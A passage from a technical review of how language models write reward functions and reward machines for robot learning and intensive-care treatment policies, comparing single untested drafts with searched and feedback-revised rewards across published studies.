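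Using the sum of the progress values as the reward lowered the average to 0.45. The largest drops included the kettle task, where success fell from 0.83 to 0, and a bottle-cap task, where it fell from 0.94 to 0.04. This direct reward did slightly better on a few other tasks, including some throwing and catching tasks. These comparison runs used only one seed per task.

Sarukkai and colleagues removed the library on three tasks, and it mattered on one. Success at an underarm catch fell from 0.76 to 0 because the model had averaged the object's velocity into its measure of progress. The library may have steered the model away from velocity by containing only distances and angles. In another test, the model had to write the bins itself. It guessed the wrong ranges for several values, and success at swinging a cup fell from 0.97 to 0.

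ProgressCounts still had a success rate of 0.07 or lower on six of the 20 tasks, including stacking blocks. On another of the six, in which the hands throw and catch two objects, a much longer training run raised the success rate to 0.55, so at least some of these failures were due to too little training.

### Reward machines

PRM4RL's $\Psi$ computes the stage from the current state alone. This is enough for stacking, where the positions of the cubes and the gripper reveal the stage, but not for a task such as touching a triangle and then a circle, because a robot on its way to the circle can be in the same state as one that hasn't touched anything yet.

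A reward machine adds the memory needed to track the stage of a task. It is a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, where each arrow has a condition and a reward. The machine starts in one state. When the condition on an arrow leaving the current state becomes true, the machine follows that arrow and gives its reward. For "pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball", the machine needs four states, and the current state shows how many of the three objects the robot has picked up.

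In *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes reward machines along with Python code that checks the conditions. A second model criticizes each draft before training. In one task, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. Picking up the key adds 0.1 to the reward and dropping it subtracts 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two. GPT-4o's first draft left out the case of a dropped key, and a person had to point out the omission.

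People also rescaled the rewards for all of the Meta-World robot tasks, because with the original rewards agents got stuck partway, for example by grasping an object without moving it to its goal. The final machines for these tasks are therefore not single-pass. The conditions were fine, so GPT-4o again had more trouble with the size of the rewards than with the order of events.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, tested machines written without feedback. The open model Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) read the descriptions of 12 tasks, listed the facts that matter, such as "the drawer is open", and wrote a machine for each task. Over ten runs per task, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, which is easy to notice. When the model received the expert's list of facts, all 120 were correct.

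Most of these instructions already specify the order of the steps, as in "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box." The prompt also describes physical constraints, such as a lock that must be open before the drawer can move. The result shows that a fairly small model can reliably translate an explicit procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the model could work out the procedure itself.

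The same model then judges from camera images which facts hold. The table gives policies' success rates on four robot-arm tasks. The first column shows results without a machine, where the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the whole task was complete.

| Task | No machine | Machine, model's labels | Machine, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
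| Close both, then lock them | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These policies trained with the expert's machines rather than the generated ones. Given how often the two were equivalent, this probably makes little difference.

The weak result on the second task comes from perception errors. The model correctly identified whether the window was fully open in only 59% of cases. To reduce the effect of these errors, the system keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of treating every label as correct. Without these probabilities, the success rate on the task was 0.16.

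Parac and colleagues also tested directly whether memory helps. They showed a vision-language model shuffled images of an agent visiting a triangle and then a circle, and asked it to estimate progress. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the system first found the moment the agent reached the triangle and then had the model judge the two parts separately.

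### When the plan is wrong

The main objection to all of these methods is that a wrong plan produces a smooth, well-behaved reward for the wrong procedure. Fan, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, write that language models often propose subgoals that sound plausible but are infeasible or irrelevant in the given environment. They attribute this partly to using one model to both write and check the plan.

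*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies the invariance theorem for potential-based reward shaping. If the LLM's scores enter the reward only through a potential function, even arbitrarily wrong scores can only slow learning, not change which policies are optimal.

This reply keeps a quicker solution preferable even when the plan omits it. Suppose the plan for turning on a faucet is to reach the handle, grasp it and turn it, but pushing it from one side would be quicker. A robot that pushes gets no credit for grasping or turning, but it still gets the success bonus. Over the whole episode, the shaping terms add up to the same amount for pushing as for grasping, so pushing remains the better policy. Text2Reward's few-shot faucet code did not ensure this, because the robot could keep earning reward for as long as it grasped the handle.

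But the learner still has to discover pushing by accident, as it would with a sparse reward, while the shaped reward draws it towards grasping first. This slows learning, and with a limited training budget the learner could easily never discover pushing. The reply answers the worry that the robot will end up preferring the wrong procedure much better than the worry that it will fail to learn the right one.

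The reply also requires a separate, correct success reward. PRM4RL has one, but in RM-VLM the reward machine supplies the entire reward, so a machine with the wrong final condition changes the task. ARM-FM adds the machine's reward to the environment's own. Castanyer and colleagues argue that this preserves the optimal policy as long as no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds any reward the agent could collect without finishing.

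A second reply is that plans don't have to be very good. In *SCOPE* (2025), which trains agents for a text-based crafting game, replacing a language model's subgoals with hand-made ones raised the success rate by only 2%. But crafting is more forgiving than robotics, because an agent that has made a plank still has it on the next turn, while a robot can drop the cube it has picked up.

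## How reliable one untested draft is

A reward with sensible stages can still fail its user, and it can do so at several points. When researchers report that a generated objective works, they may mean any of four things:

- the code runs
- it expresses the instruction, so that following the instruction scores higher than not following it
- an optimizer can learn from it, or plan with it
- the robot ends up doing what the user wanted.

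Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

### A kettle, a bucket and an upside-down robot

In one of the tasks used to test Eureka, two simulated hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. Ma and colleagues print an objective that GPT-4 wrote for this task with their adapted version of Language to Rewards. The objective runs without error and has six terms, each a negative distance. Two of them reward bringing the kettle's handle and spout closer to the bucket's handle.

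Suppose the kettle's spout is 20 cm from its handle. The two distances are 0 and 20 cm when the spout is at the bucket's handle, and 20 and 0 cm when the kettle's handle is there. They also add up to 20 cm when any point on the line between the spout and the kettle's handle is there. These terms therefore don't reward bringing the spout to the bucket any more than bringing the kettle's handle there. The code runs but doesn't express the instruction, and the trained policy succeeded 7% of the time.

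The benchmark's own test for this task requires the spout to be within 5 cm of the bucket. A reward that gives 1 whenever the test is met expresses the task about as well as code can. But an untrained policy has to set 52 numbers at every step and will hardly ever bring a held kettle to a held bucket by accident, so it has nothing to learn from. The Stack Cube reward from Text2Reward failed less obviously. It gave the highest value to a finished stack, but the robot still never let go of the cube.

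In Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues describe a reward generated from the instruction "Control the Ant to lie down". The code ran, lying down scored well, and the policy learned to do it in 98% of rollouts. But the instruction did not specify which way up the robot should be. After watching the result, a user said the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 then rewrote the reward, and a new policy lay the right way up.

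Small losses at each step compound. In the manual check of Text2Reward's code, 87% of the zero-shot functions ran. If each of the other three properties held in 80% of the drafts that had passed the earlier steps (an invented figure), 45% of all drafts would satisfy the user. Repairing every crash would raise this only to 51%, so a low rate of code errors is weak evidence that a draft is good.

### Instructions that leave something out

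Benchmarks mostly cannot detect the Ant's kind of failure, because the benchmark's test defines success and no user is there to object. Ma and colleagues did ask people for their preference, showing 20 of them pairs of videos of a simulated humanoid running. One policy had trained on Eureka's best reward, which the system had selected for forward progress, and the other on a reward that GPT-4 revised in response to a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second gait, although it was slightly slower. The task was to "run as fast as possible", but people evidently also wanted the robot to look stable.

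Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet, which can pull either the handle or the edge of the door. Both open the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot.

A better language model would help with some of this. Most people who ask a robot to lie down want it the right way up, and a model could assume so or ask before it writes any code. Asking would still count as a single pass, since nobody has run anything yet. Cases where users don't know what they have left out until they see the robot do it are harder, because better code can't supply a preference they haven't formed yet.

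### The best of several drafts

A model that samples its answers writes a different reward each time, and some drafts will be much better than others. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of working, the best of five will work 83% of the time.

Real drafts are not that independent, because they come from the same model and prompt. Suppose the model always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the others. A single draft then works 30% of the time on average, and taking the best of five doesn't improve that. This makes it hard to infer the success rate of a single draft from a published figure. If the 90% reported for Language to Rewards is a best of ten, the single-draft rate could be anywhere from 21%, if all the tasks are equally hard, to 90%, if each task either always works or never does.

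Choosing the best draft requires a measure of success as well as trial runs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models, rather than people, write the measures from a description of the task. Three generated "analyzers" vote on the best candidate. The system still has to train a policy on each candidate.

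Its results show how far the average can fall below the best. The researchers ran the whole search ten times per task with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, then retrained policies on each of the ten final rewards with four new random seeds.

| Task and measure | Expert reward | Average of ten | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
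| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The best of ten drafts beat the expert reward on four of the five tasks, but the average did worse than the expert reward on all five. Reruns with other small and mid-sized models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder, gave nearly the same pattern.

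These averages cover ten search winners rather than untested drafts. Each reward was the best candidate from a search with eight candidates per round and five rounds of revision. If the typical winner of such a search performs worse than the expert reward, a typical first draft from the same model very likely does too. The study didn't include any model comparable to the strongest of late 2026, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

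The scores in the best-of-ten column are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the winner by the same scores they report, and a high score can come from luck as well as quality. On the cabinet task, the best reward scored 0.82 with the random seed used during the search but 0.52 with new seeds, so part of the higher score came from a lucky training run.

A human-written success measure made the outcome more predictable on some tasks. When LEARN-Opt used the measures in the table to make its selections, the Ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation across the ten runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter improved in the same way. The humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and the cartpole got slightly worse.

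### What feedback adds

Ma and colleagues tested whether extra training runs help more when used to try more first drafts or to revise drafts with feedback. In each round of Eureka, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and GPT-4 revises the best one using a summary of its training. In the comparison version, GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts and revised none. The best of the 32 did worse than Eureka after two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks.

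Eureka's first-round rewards were also worse than the experts' on average, and Ma and colleagues call the initial performance "sub-par". The first-round score is for the best of 16 drafts, chosen by the benchmark's measure of success, so a single draft would typically have done worse. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of the 29 tasks.

The summary Eureka gives GPT-4 normally lists the value of every reward term at intervals during training. When Ma and colleagues reduced it to the success measure alone, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. GPT-4 therefore made good use of seeing how large each term was and whether it changed. For example, its prompt includes an instruction to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. In a first draft, the model has to guess these magnitudes, which is where Text2Reward's zero-shot code for lifting a cube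 went wrong.

In its first round, Eureka did better than the adapted Language to Rewards when GPT-4 wrote 16 single-pass objectives with each. This suggests that free-form code has more potential than a fixed list of terms, at least if somebody picks the best of 16. The size of the advantage depends on choices that Ma and colleagues had to make for the baseline. They weighted all its terms equally and used one template for all 20 two-handed tasks. They acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult, because there is no obvious limit to how much an engineer should tune the template.

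### Checks that need no training

Some bad drafts can be detected in seconds. Running the code catches crashes, and evaluating each term on a few typical states would catch a reward that gives 0.066 for a lift but 0.2 for a grasp. Xie and colleagues suggest checking early what the code means to save training time, though they didn't build such a check.

CARD (2024) goes further by testing a reward on trajectories the system already has. It adds up the new reward over each recorded episode and checks whether the successful episodes score higher than the failed ones. If they don't, the language model revises the code. CARD uses two revisions with one model query each, compared with Eureka's five rounds of 16 queries.

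Text2Reward's published zero-shot code for Lift Cube gives slightly more reward for holding the cube 2 cm too low than for lifting it all the way. Ranking episodes by this reward would therefore put a failed episode above a successful one, and this flaw can be seen before any training.

The first draft for Stack Cube is harder to judge. Suppose two episodes each have 50 steps left when the cube reaches its place. In one, the robot holds on and collects 3 per step, for a total of 150. In the other, it lets go and collects 1 per step for four steps while the cube settles, then 5 per step, for a total of 234. The successful episode earns 56% more, so the draft passes, but the robot trained on it never let go.

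The check would be more informative if it used the learner's discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.85, letting go is worth only 3% more than holding on. The ranking is correct, but such a thin margin should worry an engineer. A ranking test mostly checks whether the code expresses the instruction, so a learner may still be unable to get from the failures to the successes even if the code passes.

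A new task may also have no successful episodes on record, unless somebody demonstrates the task or an earlier policy has already solved it. The test can catch only mistakes that its examples contain. It would have flagged the Ant's reward only if somebody had included an episode of the Ant lying on its back and marked it as bad.

### Treatment decisions in intensive care

In medicine, a reward can't be tested through trial runs, so it has to be good before anyone acts on it. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) had language models write rewards for three treatment problems: how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, how to set a ventilator, and how intensively to run dialysis. The policies learned only from hospital records, which covered 7,501, 2,168 and 857 patients respectively.

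For the single-pass baseline, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max each received a task description and a list of available measurements, and wrote a Python reward function with no further guidance. The researchers' own method, medR, gives the model much more structure. The model selects the relevant measurements, writes a function that scores the patient's health, gives old readings less weight and penalizes aggressive treatment. The reward is the change in the health score minus that penalty.

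The model writes several such candidates, and medR chooses among them with a test similar to CARD's ranking test. It computes each candidate's total reward for the recorded patients and measures how well the totals correlate with three things: survival and stable organ function, up-to-date measurements, and improvement achieved with little intervention. It then picks the candidate that best balances the three. No policy has trained on any candidate before this choice, so the chosen reward is still a single-pass reward.

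The table gives the estimated value of the resulting policies, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Source of the reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written reward | −13.1 | −24.3 | −35.0 |
| Single pass, GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Single pass, Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| Clinicians' actual decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |

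Xu and colleagues call the results of direct code generation consistently suboptimal. It never outperformed medR with GPT-4, but the comparison with hand-written rewards is more mixed. On ventilation, both single-pass rewards did at least as well as the best of the three hand-written ones. On dialysis, the confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish the four rewards. The clearest failure is GPT-5's reward for sepsis. The gap between it and the reward Qwen3-Max wrote from the same prompt is another sign of how much single drafts vary.

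GPT-5's sepsis reward also shows that checking a draft against only one measure of success can be misleading. Its totals correlated with survival at 0.73, compared with 0.68 for medR. For improvement with little intervention, the figure was only 0.50, compared with 0.69 for medR. Anyone who checked survival alone would have chosen GPT-5's reward, which produced a much worse policy than medR's.

All of these values are somewhat suspect because they depend on generated rewards. Xu and colleagues could not try the policies on patients, so they estimated from the records how much reward each would collect, using rewards from another language model, DeepSeek-R1. By this measure the doctors did worse than every policy on every task, including policies trained only on who survived. The policies may really be that much better, but it seems at least as likely that these rewards measure something other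 than good care. The experiment also changes the prompt and the selection step together, so it doesn't show which of them accounts for medR's advantage.

### When one draft is enough

The comparisons so far put the single pass at a disadvantage, because they set a model's untested draft against rewards that experts had already tuned. Experts' first drafts are not very reliable either. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered the results suboptimal. None of the experiments here compares a model's first draft with an expert's, though that comparison matters most to someone starting on a new task.

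A single draft also requires only one training run, and if it fails, the user still has a first version to revise. By contrast, one Eureka search trains 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. At the training times reported for Text2Reward, one search would take 40 to 800 hours if the policies trained one after another. Eureka avoids this by using a simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot in parallel, but not every lab has such a simulator for its own robot.

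Because the draft is code, an engineer can also read it before running it. Someone who knows what to look for could spot the absolute value in the back-flip reward. Xie and colleagues give this readability as one of their main arguments for using code rather than a neural network that outputs a score. But reading the code takes an engineer, and Xie and colleagues hope to serve general users.

The case for using an untested draft is strongest with model predictive control, where the robot acts on the objective within seconds. If 30% of drafts work and failures are independent, a user needs a little over three attempts on average. That takes three or four minutes at a minute per attempt, but between two and 33 hours with Text2Reward's training times. The user can also judge success by watching the robot, so nobody has to write a success measure, and an Ant on its back is obvious at once. Watching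 doesn't reveal everything, such as how hard the gripper is pulling on the drawer handle. On a physical robot, the first attempt should probably run in simulation.
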